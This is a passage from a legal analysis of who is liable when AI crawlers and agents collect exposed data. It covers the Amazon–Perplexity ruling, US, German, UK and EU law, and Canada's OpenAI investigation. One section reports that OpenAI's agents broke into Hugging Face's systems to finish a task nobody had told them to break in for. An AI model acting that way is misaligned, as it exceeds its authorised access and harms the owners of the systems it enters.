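The people in all these cases had decided to collect the data. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit had to decide who "accesses" a website when an AI agent uses it. In the lawsuit mentioned earlier, Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them.

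Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The trial court's reasoning was essentially the Power Ventures argument. *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026) reports the court's view that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. The assistant, "however advanced", was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". According to SCC Online's (2026) summary, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

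The decision depended on how Comet works. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers work out the next step and send back instructions, which the browser carries out on the user's computer. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI litigation, quotes the court as saying that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions.

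A company can be a "person" under the Act, so the ruling doesn't give AI firms general protection. Crawlers and many of the fetchers triggered by chatbot users run on the collecting firm's own machines and contact the data holder's server directly. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a court might treat an agent that runs and connects this way differently.

The protection is even weaker for the agents in the 2026 disclosures. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own researchers had set many of the tasks, so even if the user is the one who accesses a website, the user in those cases was the AI company or somebody working for it.

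The judges kept the ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left tort claims open and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. McCarthy, who had criticised the injunction, welcomed the result. So did EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, arguing that large companies often use the CFAA to bully smaller ones that make useful tools.

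Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, was more ambivalent. If Perplexity did not access Amazon, its users did, and they might be the next to face a claim. Goldman also expects courts to look closely at how much each AI provider does for its users, and to hold the provider responsible above some threshold that is not yet known.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September and left the ruling in place. The appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction, and the panel had sent the case back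 to the trial court.

### When nobody asked for the access

A defendant violates the CFAA only if they access a computer intentionally. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, adds that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. How intent and knowledge apply to a firm that collects data depends on whether it used a crawler or an agent.

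A firm that runs a crawler clearly intends it to access servers, but usually doesn't know what it has copied. If the data holder writes to the firm and the crawler comes back anyway, the firm can no longer plead ignorance. Under hiQ, though, it may still have committed no offence, because a letter doesn't add a technical barrier to an open server.

When an agent accesses data, it may be unclear whether any person intended the access. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke in to complete a task, though no employee had told them to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that reports of the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A company is normally criminally liable for what its employees do and intend at work, but no settled rule treats an agent's apparent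 intentions the same way. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, said such intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks this defence gets weaker with each incident. The first company whose agent hacked someone could say it hadn't known this was possible, but after several incidents no company can. This is a good argument that the companies have been reckless, but it is less clear that they knew about any particular break-in, which is closer to what the Act requires. The CFAA has an offence of recklessly causing damage, but even that requires the defendant to have intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

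Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) recalls Robert Morris, whose worm spread across the early internet in 1988 and did far more damage than he had expected. His is the best-known conviction over a program that got out of control. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. But Morris had written the break-in methods into the worm, so his case doesn't settle whether an AI company intends unauthorised access when a general-purpose model it trained finds a method that nobody at the company had thought of.

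Prosecutors also seem reluctant to bring such cases. Tucker reports that Kash Patel, the FBI director, suggested the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under current law. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, was more open to the idea. He told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents.

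### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close this gap. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, gives its name as the AI Agent Accountability Act and describes three main changes to the CFAA:

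- An operator would be liable for knowing that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against hacking, if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of it.
- The US Attorney General and the states' attorneys general could bring cases against both.

The developer rule is the bigger change, because "should have known" is a negligence standard, which a company could break without anyone there having intended or noticed the access. The rule for operators is less certain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as covering "reckless deployment" by users, which sounds easier to prove than knowledge. At the same hearing, Ohm went further than the bill, recommending strict liability for developers, which would not require the victim to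 show fault.

As these accounts describe it, the bill would change whose fault counts, but not the meaning of "authorization". It could have made a difference in the Hugging Face incident, where the access was plainly unauthorised. It would do little about an agent that reads an exposed file at an open address, because a court might still find that no hacking took place. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when the current session ends, and the senators would then have to reintroduce it.

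### Germany and the United Kingdom

German law resolves much of the uncertainty by limiting the offence to protected data. Under section 202a of the Criminal Code, a person commits an offence by gaining access to data that was not meant for them and was specially secured against unauthorised access, if they overcame that security to do so. If the holder left the data open, the security requirement is not met, whatever the visitor knew or wanted.

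Berlin prosecutors applied the rule this way in 2021. Lilith Wittmann, a security researcher, had found that a canvassing app belonging to the CDU, one of Germany's largest parties, exposed the personal data of about 18,500 campaign workers. The party filed a criminal complaint and later withdrew it, and the prosecutors closed the case because the data was unprotected.

But even weak security can be enough to make access unauthorised. A German programmer looking into a fault for a client found a plain-text password in e-commerce software. The password opened a database with details of about 700,000 shoppers. A local court in Jülich at first refused to try the programmer because it held that such weak protection did not count. A higher court in Aachen disagreed, and in January 2024 the Jülich court fined the programmer €3,000. By that reasoning, a firm whose agent logged in with one of the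 working keys in Common Crawl could not defend itself by arguing that the developer had published the key.

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not require that the holder set up a barrier or that the visitor obtain anything. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it is. Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control access nor consent from someone who does.

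Hacking law can reach even a failed attempt to gain access. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, had donated to a tsunami appeal online and then begun to suspect that the website was fake. He typed extra characters into its address to see whether the server would give access to folders it should have protected. It did not, but in 2005 a London court still convicted him. The judge expressed regret and fined him £400.

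Whether fetching exposed data is an offence under British law therefore depends mostly on consent and knowledge. An organisation that runs a public website implicitly consents to people opening its pages, but it is unclear whether that consent covers a file it put there by mistake. The OBR, for example, put its forecast on a public website but had not agreed to anyone reading it early. A crawler's operator would normally have a good defence, because it doesn't know what the crawler is collecting. An employee who discovered that the crawler was copying a hospital's records and let it continue would have a much weaker defence.

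### Unlinked addresses, notices and open sign-ups

These rules give fairly consistent answers for an open page or a stolen password. They diverge at the three degrees in between:

| Degree of barrier | US, following hiQ | Kerr's rule | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: unlinked address | Probably authorised | Authorised | No offence | Depends on implied consent and knowledge |
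| 3: request not to crawl | Probably authorised | Authorised | No offence | The request is evidence against consent |
| 4: step anyone can complete | Unsettled | Depends on whether the step authenticates anyone | Depends on whether the step counts as special security | An offence if the visitor knew the owner did not consent |

At degree 2, the main uncertainty in the United States is how courts outside the Ninth Circuit would rule, because that circuit's decisions bind only the federal courts in its own region. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, left the question open in Auernheimer. The Supreme Court has not ruled on exposed data.

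The law is less certain at degree 3, where a site prohibits access in writing. LinkedIn had banned crawling in its robots.txt file and sent a cease-and-desist letter, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, treated neither as a barrier to access. The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, wrote in EF Cultural Travel v. Zefer (2003) that an explicit statement on a website could make access unauthorised. The Supreme Court did not settle the disagreement in Van Buren, because it left open whether written limits count. An American firm that ignores robots.txt is therefore probably safe from a hacking charge in California and somewhat less safe in Massachusetts.

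Degree 4 is the hardest because it covers steps with very different purposes. A token that the server issues automatically to every browser does not check who anyone is, so it is hard to see as a gate. A sign-up page looks more like one, even if it accepts everybody. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by having another company access a part of the airline Ryanair's website that required an account. Any customer could create one. The judge later set the verdict aside because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 of loss, so the case settles little about accounts that anyone can create.

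Bondu's console accepted any Gmail account, but it is closer to the Ryanair case because visitors had to log in. For Georgia's election dashboard, the answer depends on who was meant to have a token. If every visitor's browser received one, a CFAA claim would probably fail at the first step. If the state had meant tokens only for paying customers, a court would have to decide whether a token requirement counts as a restriction on access when anyone can get a token.

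## What does the law require of the organisation that left the data open?

An organisation that leaves personal data open may be breaking the law even if nobody broke the law by copying it. In Europe, its duties come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and which the United Kingdom kept largely unchanged after leaving the EU. Most of these duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A data holder is normally the controller of its own customer records. A company that only handles data on a controller's behalf is a processor, and it also has a duty to keep the data secure. If the GDPR applied to the 302.ai leak, the sex doll manufacturer would probably be the controller of its customers' chats and 302.ai the processor, and both would have had a duty to protect the chats.

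### Security and default settings

Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR requires "appropriate security" for personal data, including protection against unauthorised processing and accidental loss. Under Article 32, the holder decides what is appropriate by weighing how likely and how serious the harm to people would be against the cost of protection and what current technology can do. It has to consider accidental disclosure as well as attacks. The article's measures include a process for regularly testing whether the protection works, so a company that set up a storage bucket correctly three years ago and never checked it again could still be at fault.

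Under Article 25(2), a holder's default settings must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned acts to allow it. The rule was written with social networks in mind, because few users change the defaults. It also fits other kinds of exposure, such as Bondu's console, where children's chats were open to everyone with a Gmail account although none of the children had done anything to share them.

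Share links are harder to judge. Grok's users pressed a share button, and xAI could argue that doing so was the intervention the article requires. But someone who sends a link to one friend has hardly chosen an indefinite audience, and the other people mentioned in the conversation had no say in sharing it. OpenAI would have a better argument, because its users had ticked an option to make the conversation discoverable.

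### What "appropriate" has meant in practice

The most basic measure is to check who is requesting the data. Sergic, a French property company, had rental applicants upload documents. In 2018 one applicant found that changing a number in a web address brought up other applicants' files, including identity cards, tax notices and divorce judgments. Sergic had known about the flaw for months. The French regulator, CNIL, fined it €400,000 in 2019, mainly because its server did not authenticate people before giving them the files, and partly because it kept documents too long. AT&T's iPad login page had much the same weakness, but in that case the American authorities prosecuted the people who had found it.

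Small organisations have the same duty. In December 2020 CNIL fined two self-employed doctors €3,000 and €6,000 because their badly configured equipment let anyone on the internet view thousands of medical images.

Because Article 32 takes cost into account, a holder has little excuse for leaving out a cheap measure, and most of the exposures described earlier had cheap remedies:

| How the data gets out | What the holder can do |
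|---|---|
| Public storage bucket | Block public access for the whole account, and regularly scan from outside for anything still open |
| Interface without checks | Have the server check each request, and limit how many records one visitor can fetch |
| Share link | Make the link expire, and send a noindex instruction that search engines are free to read |
| Key in a web page's code | Scan code for keys before publishing it, and replace any key that leaks |
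| Draft awaiting publication | Keep it off the public server until release, and try its address without logging in |

Some of these measures only limit the damage. An expiring link doesn't remove a copy that a crawler made before the link expired. A limit on bulk requests would have slowed the program that collected AT&T's customer addresses, but it wouldn't stop an agent that requests a single file.

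The technology available to protect data also changes. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to new S3 buckets by default, so customers have to turn that protection off before strangers can read their files. A holder who exposes data in a bucket created since then will find it harder to blame a confusing product.

### The Facebook phone-number scrape

The largest European penalty for letting outsiders collect data in bulk concerned a Facebook feature that worked as designed. It let people find their friends by uploading the phone numbers in their contacts. Between January 2018 and September 2019, strangers uploaded random sequences of digits instead. When a sequence matched a user's number, Facebook showed them the account, and they copied its public details and added the number. In April 2021, someone published the resulting data on about 533 million people online.

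Even users who had hidden their phone numbers were exposed to this. The Bundesgerichtshof (2024), Germany's Federal Court of Justice, explained in a related case that one setting controlled who could see a number and another controlled who could use it to find the account. The second was set to "all" by default, so a person could set their number to "only me" and still let any Facebook user who guessed it confirm whose it was. Since anybody can open a Facebook account, the data was roughly at degree 4.

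Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises Meta, Facebook's owner, because the company has its European headquarters there. According to the DPC's *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset* (2022), it fined Meta €265 million in November 2022 and ordered it to change its practices, and the other European regulators agreed. The DPC found breaches of Article 25 of the GDPR, which covers design and defaults, so it didn't have to show that anyone had broken into a system. The Record's *Meta fined $275 million over data scraping practices that violated GDPR* reports that Meta had three months to comply and had already stopped people from scraping by phone number during the period in question.

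Four years later, Meta has probably not paid, because an Irish fine isn't payable until a court confirms it and Meta appealed. The High Court paused the appeal in 2024 to wait for a related case in the EU courts. The Irish Times' *Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead, Court of Appeal rules* (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal restarted it in March 2025. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) still listed the appeal as pending in April 2026. By then it had imposed more than €4 billion in fines in total and collected about €20 million. The orders that come with the fines may matter more, at least in the short run. Silicon Republic reports that the High Court judge said Meta had made the required changes to the DPC's satisfaction.

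### Who has to prove what

A data subject who sues usually knows very little about how the holder protected its servers. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with this problem in a Bulgarian case, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had got into the national tax agency's systems and published data on more than 6 million people. Several hundred of them sued. The woman whose case reached the CJEU asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might use her data to blackmail or even kidnap her. A court in Sofia had dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

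The CJEU has held that a breach does not by itself prove that the holder's security measures were inappropriate, since even good security sometimes fails, according to *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024). But the holder has to prove that its measures were appropriate. A written policy isn't enough. The national court has to examine what the measures were, how the holder applied them and what effect they had in practice, according to ICLR, a publisher of law reports.

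The agency had also argued that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders. The court held that such an attack does not in itself excuse a holder. Under Article 82(3), a holder escapes liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

These rules are harder on a holder that left its data open than on one that was hacked. The tax agency could at least produce documents about its defences. A company whose server gave customer records to anyone who requested them would have to explain why requiring no authentication was appropriate, which is close to impossible for private records. It might argue that a contractor made the mistake, or that it scanned regularly and fixed the error within a day. Those facts could reduce a fine, but they would not easily show that the company bore no responsibility.

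### What losing control of data is worth

A breach of the rules entitles data subjects to compensation only if it caused them some damage, and they often can't point to a theft or a fraud. The Bundesgerichtshof addressed this in November 2024, in a claim by one of the Facebook users, whose record contained his phone number, user ID, name, gender and workplace. A court in Bonn had awarded him €250, but an appeal court in Cologne had dismissed the whole claim because it saw no real damage.

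The Bundesgerichtshof overturned most of that decision. Following the CJEU, it held that losing control of one's data, even briefly, can itself be damage. The man did not have to show that anyone had misused his number or that he had suffered anxiety, though proven distress could increase the award. The judges had no objection to an award of about €100 for loss of control alone and doubted that less than €10 would be enough.

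The Cologne court had never settled whether Meta had broken the law, so the judges assumed a breach without deciding the point and sent the case back. They indicated that the "all" default probably fell short of Article 25(2), unless the man had validly consented to it.

At €100 a person, a leak affecting a million people could in theory cost €100 million, but most people never sue. Claimants also have to prove that they lost control of their data, and a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not count. This was easy for the Facebook users because their records were circulating online, but it would be much harder for the people in 302.ai's chat logs if nobody can show that a stranger downloaded the logs. A holder that kept no access logs would struggle to prove that its security was adequate, but its customers would also struggle to prove that anyone took their data.

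Under the judgment, courts setting the amount of compensation should consider how many people could see the data, for how long, and whether the person can regain control of it, for instance by having it removed from the internet and its archives. A person can change an exposed phone number but can't recall a medical record from every developer who downloaded a training set containing it. By the same reasoning, the organisation that exposed the medical record should pay more.

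### Preventing copies of a public page

The Meta and Bulgarian cases were about data that should not have been so easy to reach. In December 2025 the CJEU went further and considered copies of a page that was meant to be public. The case involved Russmedia, which runs a Romanian website for classified advertisements. In August 2018, someone posted an advertisement there falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number, according to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025). Russmedia removed it within an hour of hearing from her, but LexBlog notes that other websites had already reproduced it.

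The court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements, rejecting its argument that it only hosted what they wrote. Korpisaari (2026) explains in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* that a marketplace can be a joint controller with the user who posted the unlawful content, and that it can't use the EU's liability exemption for hosting companies to limit its duties under the GDPR.

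Before publication, the operator has to identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If not, it has to refuse the advertisement unless the person concerned has explicitly consented or another exception applies. In its press release, the CJEU (2025) adds that the operator "must endeavour to prevent" other websites from copying and unlawfully republishing such advertisements.

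It is unclear how anyone could prevent copying. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reads the judgment as telling publishers to consider technical measures that can block it, while Conventus Law notes that the court did not specify which measures would be enough. A website can detect and slow down bots, but it can't stop a visitor from taking a screenshot. The word "endeavour" suggests that the operator must make a serious attempt but need not guarantee success. Together with the Bulgarian ruling, this should mean that a copy on another site does not prove a failure, though the operator would have to show what it had tried.

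A robots.txt rule would probably carry some legal weight as part of such an attempt, but not much on its own, because it doesn't block access. The judgment could also affect chatbot companies that host shared conversations, since they create and serve pages that often contain health details. A court might distinguish these pages from advertisements because users usually share their own conversations, not a stranger's photographs.

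### The regulators' joint statements

Data protection authorities outside the EU have reached similar conclusions. In August 2023, twelve of them, including those of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Hong Kong, published a joint statement on data scraping, the automated extraction of data from websites. They wrote that privacy law in most countries protects personal information even when it is publicly accessible, and that websites hosting it must guard it against unlawful scraping. They also warned that mass scraping can be a data breach that the host must report.

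The authorities sent the statement to the owners of large social networks, along with a list of suggested measures. A host could limit how many profiles one account may view in an hour or a day, watch for new accounts that search for other people unusually fast, and block network addresses that show bot-like activity. It could also send scrapers legal demands to stop and delete the data they took.

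Sixteen authorities signed a second statement, issued in October 2024 after discussions with the companies. It took account of the companies' complaint that scrapers keep adapting and are hard to tell from ordinary users. The authorities answered that hosts should combine several safeguards and update them regularly, and that smaller companies have these duties too. One safeguard they suggested was putting random strings in user account addresses to make them harder to guess.

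Neither statement is binding. They describe how the authorities interpret laws they already enforce, and a court could disagree. They were also written mainly for social networks, whose pages are meant to be seen. An organisation that never meant to publish its data has less to weigh against protecting it, because it would lose nothing by blocking public access.

### Is the holder being punished for someone else's act?

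Companies often object that these rules punish the victim. After the 2022 fine, Meta told The Record that "unauthorized data scraping is unacceptable and against our rules". In ITPro's *"Unacceptable" data scraping lands Meta a £228m data protection fine*, an adviser at the security company WithSecure argued that Meta should not be the scapegoat. The Bulgarian tax agency made the same argument in court.

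Nobody has publicly identified the people who scraped Facebook, and the Bundesgerichtshof accepted that Meta could not tell the claimant who they were. When scrapers cannot be identified, the organisation that held the data is the only party anyone can fine or sue, whatever its share of the blame.

Regulators reply that they penalise holders for their own decisions. Meta, not the scrapers, chose "all" as the default search setting. A holder that took proper care also has a defence, because the CJEU has held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. Data subjects are victims too, and they have far less power than the holder to prevent the harm. A Facebook user could have changed the search setting, but only after realising that hiding their phone number did not stop others from using it to find them.

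This reply is convincing for an open storage bucket or a careless default setting, where the holder could have prevented the problem with little effort. It is weaker for Russmedia, which had published the page for anyone to read and took it down quickly. A duty to stop copying can also affect harmless collectors, such as archives and researchers, because tools that block bots rarely distinguish them by purpose.

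Courts and regulators may give a host conflicting instructions. In 2017, when hiQ sued LinkedIn, an American judge ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking hiQ's programs from public profiles. Regulators in other countries have since told LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, to protect such profiles from unlawful scraping. LinkedIn could have complied with both only if hiQ's scraping was lawful in those countries, and it would have had to judge that for itself.

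### Open servers in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and separate rules cover fields such as health care.

SkyMed, which sells memberships for emergency medical travel, left a cloud database of about 130,000 membership records open to anyone, and a security researcher found it in 2019. SkyMed told customers that no medical information had been visible and that there was no sign of misuse. In its 2020 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had not checked, and had only confirmed that the database was open before deleting it. Some of the records did contain health information. SkyMed settled by agreeing to run a proper security programme and have outsiders assess it every two years. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose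 one for a first violation of this kind.

Health regulators can demand money from an organisation that leaves patient records open. St. Joseph Health, a California hospital group, bought a server whose file-sharing software let anyone on the internet read the files by default, and nobody changed the settings. For about a year, until February 2012, people could find records of 31,800 patients through Google and other search engines. In 2016 the group paid $2.14 million to settle with the Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the health-privacy law HIPAA. The department's complaint was essentially that St. Joseph had installed the server without properly checking what it exposed.

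In both cases the regulators acted against the data holder, not against whoever had read the files. Neither settlement paid the data subjects, and patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so they have to rely on state law. A German court could award a patient €100 for the same exposure without proof of misuse, if the patient showed that someone had obtained the record.

### When the data is a business secret

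Much exposed data isn't personal. The business plans and the clinical-trial document that Axios found among Claude's shared artifacts may have contained little or no personal data. Trade secret law usually protects such material. Under it, a careless holder may lose its claim against the people who took the information, rather than face a fine as it might under privacy law.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if it has economic value because it is not generally known, and only if its owner "has taken reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive has nearly the same test. Courts look at whether the owner used the obvious controls, but they don't expect perfect security.

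In 2020 a Delaware court refused an injunction to Smash Franchise Partners, an American company that sold franchises for crushing rubbish, because it had not taken reasonable steps to protect any secrets it had shared on Zoom calls. A man who was planning a competing company had joined the calls. Smash gave the link to anyone who showed interest, used the same meeting code every time, and turned on neither a password nor the waiting room. An unlinked file with no password seems similarly unprotected, and lawyers for a firm that collected one would probably make the comparison.

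Making some of the data public does not always destroy a trade secret. Compulife, which compiles life insurance prices, let anyone request individual quotes on its website. Competitors used a bot to request more than 43 million quotes, which reproduced a large part of the database. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking so many quotes with a bot could be improper even though each one was publicly available. The same court upheld a finding against the competitors in 2024. A company that limits bulk requests therefore has a stronger legal claim as well as better protection, because the limit shows that it never meant to give away the whole collection.

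The American statute also covers information that someone receives by "accident or mistake". A firm that learns it has another company's secret before it has materially changed its position in reliance on it can be liable if it then uses or discloses the secret. This could help a company that made one error in generally sound security, provided that it finds out who has the copy and tells them before the information spreads. It helps much less once the file is in a public archive that thousands of developers have downloaded, because the information may no longer be secret.

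## What does privacy law require of the AI firm that collected the data?

If an exposed file contains personal data, the firm that copied it has its own duties, regardless of the holder's mistake. Privacy law in Europe and Canada requires a justification for collecting personal data, and the fact that a server is open is not one. These rules matter a great deal for chat logs, résumés and medical records, but little for something like Georgia's election totals, which describe no individual.

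### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

In April 2023, Canada's federal privacy commissioner began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal information without consent. A month later, the office replaced this with a broader joint investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

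The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used when the investigation began. The regulators took written submissions, interviewed OpenAI employees and tested ChatGPT themselves. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security and confidentiality, so much of what the regulators know about the training data comes from the company.

More than 99% of the text OpenAI used in the main stage of training came from publicly accessible websites. It took some from existing collections such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and gathered the rest with its own crawler, GPTBot. OpenAI said it did not bypass paywalls or logins. If so, it collected nothing at degree 5 and probably little at degree 4. It removed duplicates, pirated material and some harmful content, and for GPT-4 it also removed sites dedicated to compiling personal information. It did not exclude social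 media or websites aimed at children.

OpenAI argued that Canadian law did not apply to anything it did before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, because it had no office or staff in Canada. The regulators answered that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly from information about people in Canada.

### Why the collection was too broad

The regulators accepted that building a chatbot was an appropriate purpose, but objected to how much personal information OpenAI had gathered for it. OpenAI said this information was incidental to its aim of collecting varied text. The regulators agreed that OpenAI had not targeted individuals, but found that the datasets must have contained a significant amount of personal information, including medical details, opinions on sensitive subjects and information about children.

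The regulators then asked whether OpenAI could have trained the models in a less intrusive way at a similar cost. OpenAI said it could not have. But during the investigation it developed a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other identifying details of private individuals before training. The regulators concluded that, with "innovation and forethought", less intrusive methods would have been available earlier.

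That doesn't necessarily follow, since a tool that works in 2026 might not have been feasible when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. Another part of the same investigation supports a better argument. At the time, OpenAI was already running a commercial filter over the ChatGPT conversations it used for training, and the regulators found this use proportionate, partly because of the filter. The company was therefore taking more care with its own users' information than with that of people who had never dealt with it.

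### Why an open page is not consent

Canadian private-sector privacy law depends mostly on consent. The federal law allows implied consent, but organisations generally need express consent if the information is sensitive or people would not reasonably expect the use.

OpenAI said it had implied consent. It argued that it could not contact everyone mentioned in trillions of words, that it had published a privacy policy, and that people expect less privacy for information posted without access restrictions. It cited a 2025 Alberta judgment about Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in which the court said that people who post without using privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts.

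The regulators replied that a search engine leads people to a page, whereas ChatGPT was a new kind of product that wrote its own text, some of it false. They said someone who posted on a forum years earlier could not have expected their posts to help train it, and that some of the information was too sensitive for implied consent in any case.

OpenAI argued that when information somebody else has posted about a person is accessible without restrictions, the company can reasonably assume that it was "lawfully and appropriately published", and that other laws deal with unlawful disclosure. A firm that had copied an open storage bucket would need much the same argument. The regulators rejected OpenAI's argument because people may not know that information about them is online. Quebec's regulator added that OpenAI should consider the context of a publication and not collect the information if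 in doubt.

None of the four offices examined a leaked database. But their reasoning applies more strongly to leaked records, because a patient whose clinic leaves a server open didn't post the records and has no reason to expect strangers to read them.

### "Publicly accessible" and "publicly available"

The federal, British Columbian and Albertan laws exempt "publicly available" information from their consent requirements, but only if it comes from a source listed in the regulations under each law. Information does not qualify merely because it is on an open web page. The federal list consists of telephone and professional directories, public registries, court records, and publications such as newspapers and books if the person supplied the information.

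The regulators concluded that most of what OpenAI had scraped was publicly accessible but not publicly available. Social media profiles, for example, are outside the federal exemption for publicly available information. OpenAI had not relied on the exemption to justify scraping web pages, though it suggested that some of its licensed news articles might qualify.

None of these lists includes an exposed customer database. Alberta's rule also requires that it be reasonable to assume that the person provided the information. In the Clearview case, the judge found Alberta's exemption so narrow that it violated freedom of expression, and widened it by striking out the reference to magazines, books and newspapers. But the judge took "publication" to mean something intentionally made public, so even the wider exemption doesn't cover data exposed by mistake.

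### Three answers on consent

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but negotiated with the regulators. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the company had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and had used the new filter in training its current models. It also promised to explain more clearly where its training data comes from and to send quarterly progress reports.

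In OpenAI's tests, the filter found 98% to 99% of the personal information in a standard benchmark and wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of other text. At that rate, it would miss 10,000 to 20,000 of every million personal details. Even if the filter masks a person's name, their account of their illness may still identify them.

All four offices found that OpenAI had broken the law with the old models, but they disagreed about whether its changes had solved the consent problem:

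| Office | Can OpenAI get consent for text from the open web? | Outcome on consent |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Yes, it can be implied if the safeguards keep working | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Not by the methods used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; no conclusion on later models | Unresolved |
| Quebec | Sometimes, if people were properly informed when they supplied the information | Unresolved |

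The federal office reasoned that far more people now know how companies train chatbots, and that the filter greatly reduces the risk to them. It acknowledged that future datasets will probably still contain some information posted without the person's knowledge, but thought the amount might be relatively small.

The laws of British Columbia and Alberta are more specific about when an organisation can infer consent. It usually has to show that people voluntarily gave it the information for a particular purpose, or that it notified them and gave them a chance to refuse. OpenAI had done neither, and a better filter could not change that. Quebec's regulator wanted OpenAI to check its sources so it could show that people had been told what might happen to their information and that nobody had published it without permission.

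The federal answer is easier for an AI company to comply with, but it stretches the idea of consent to cover people who don't know there is anything to consent to. It amounts to a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. The western provinces interpret consent more literally, which may leave no lawful way to train on the open web. The difference has had little practical effect on OpenAI so far, because the offices made recommendations and imposed no fine.

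### The European test

European law makes the weighing of risks and benefits explicit. Under the GDPR, consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, and AI companies usually rely on another, called legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national regulators agree on common interpretations, finished its general guidance on this ground on 10 November 2026. That guidance, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), sets three conditions, all of which a company must meet. The company should document its assessment before it starts processing the data.

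More specific guidance for AI is still in draft. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) were open for comment until 30 October 2026 and cover only scraping by private organisations to train models. Suppose such a crawl had picked up the 302.ai chat logs.

The firm's **legitimate interest** must be lawful, clearly stated and real. This requirement is rarely an obstacle. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that developing a chatbot can qualify.

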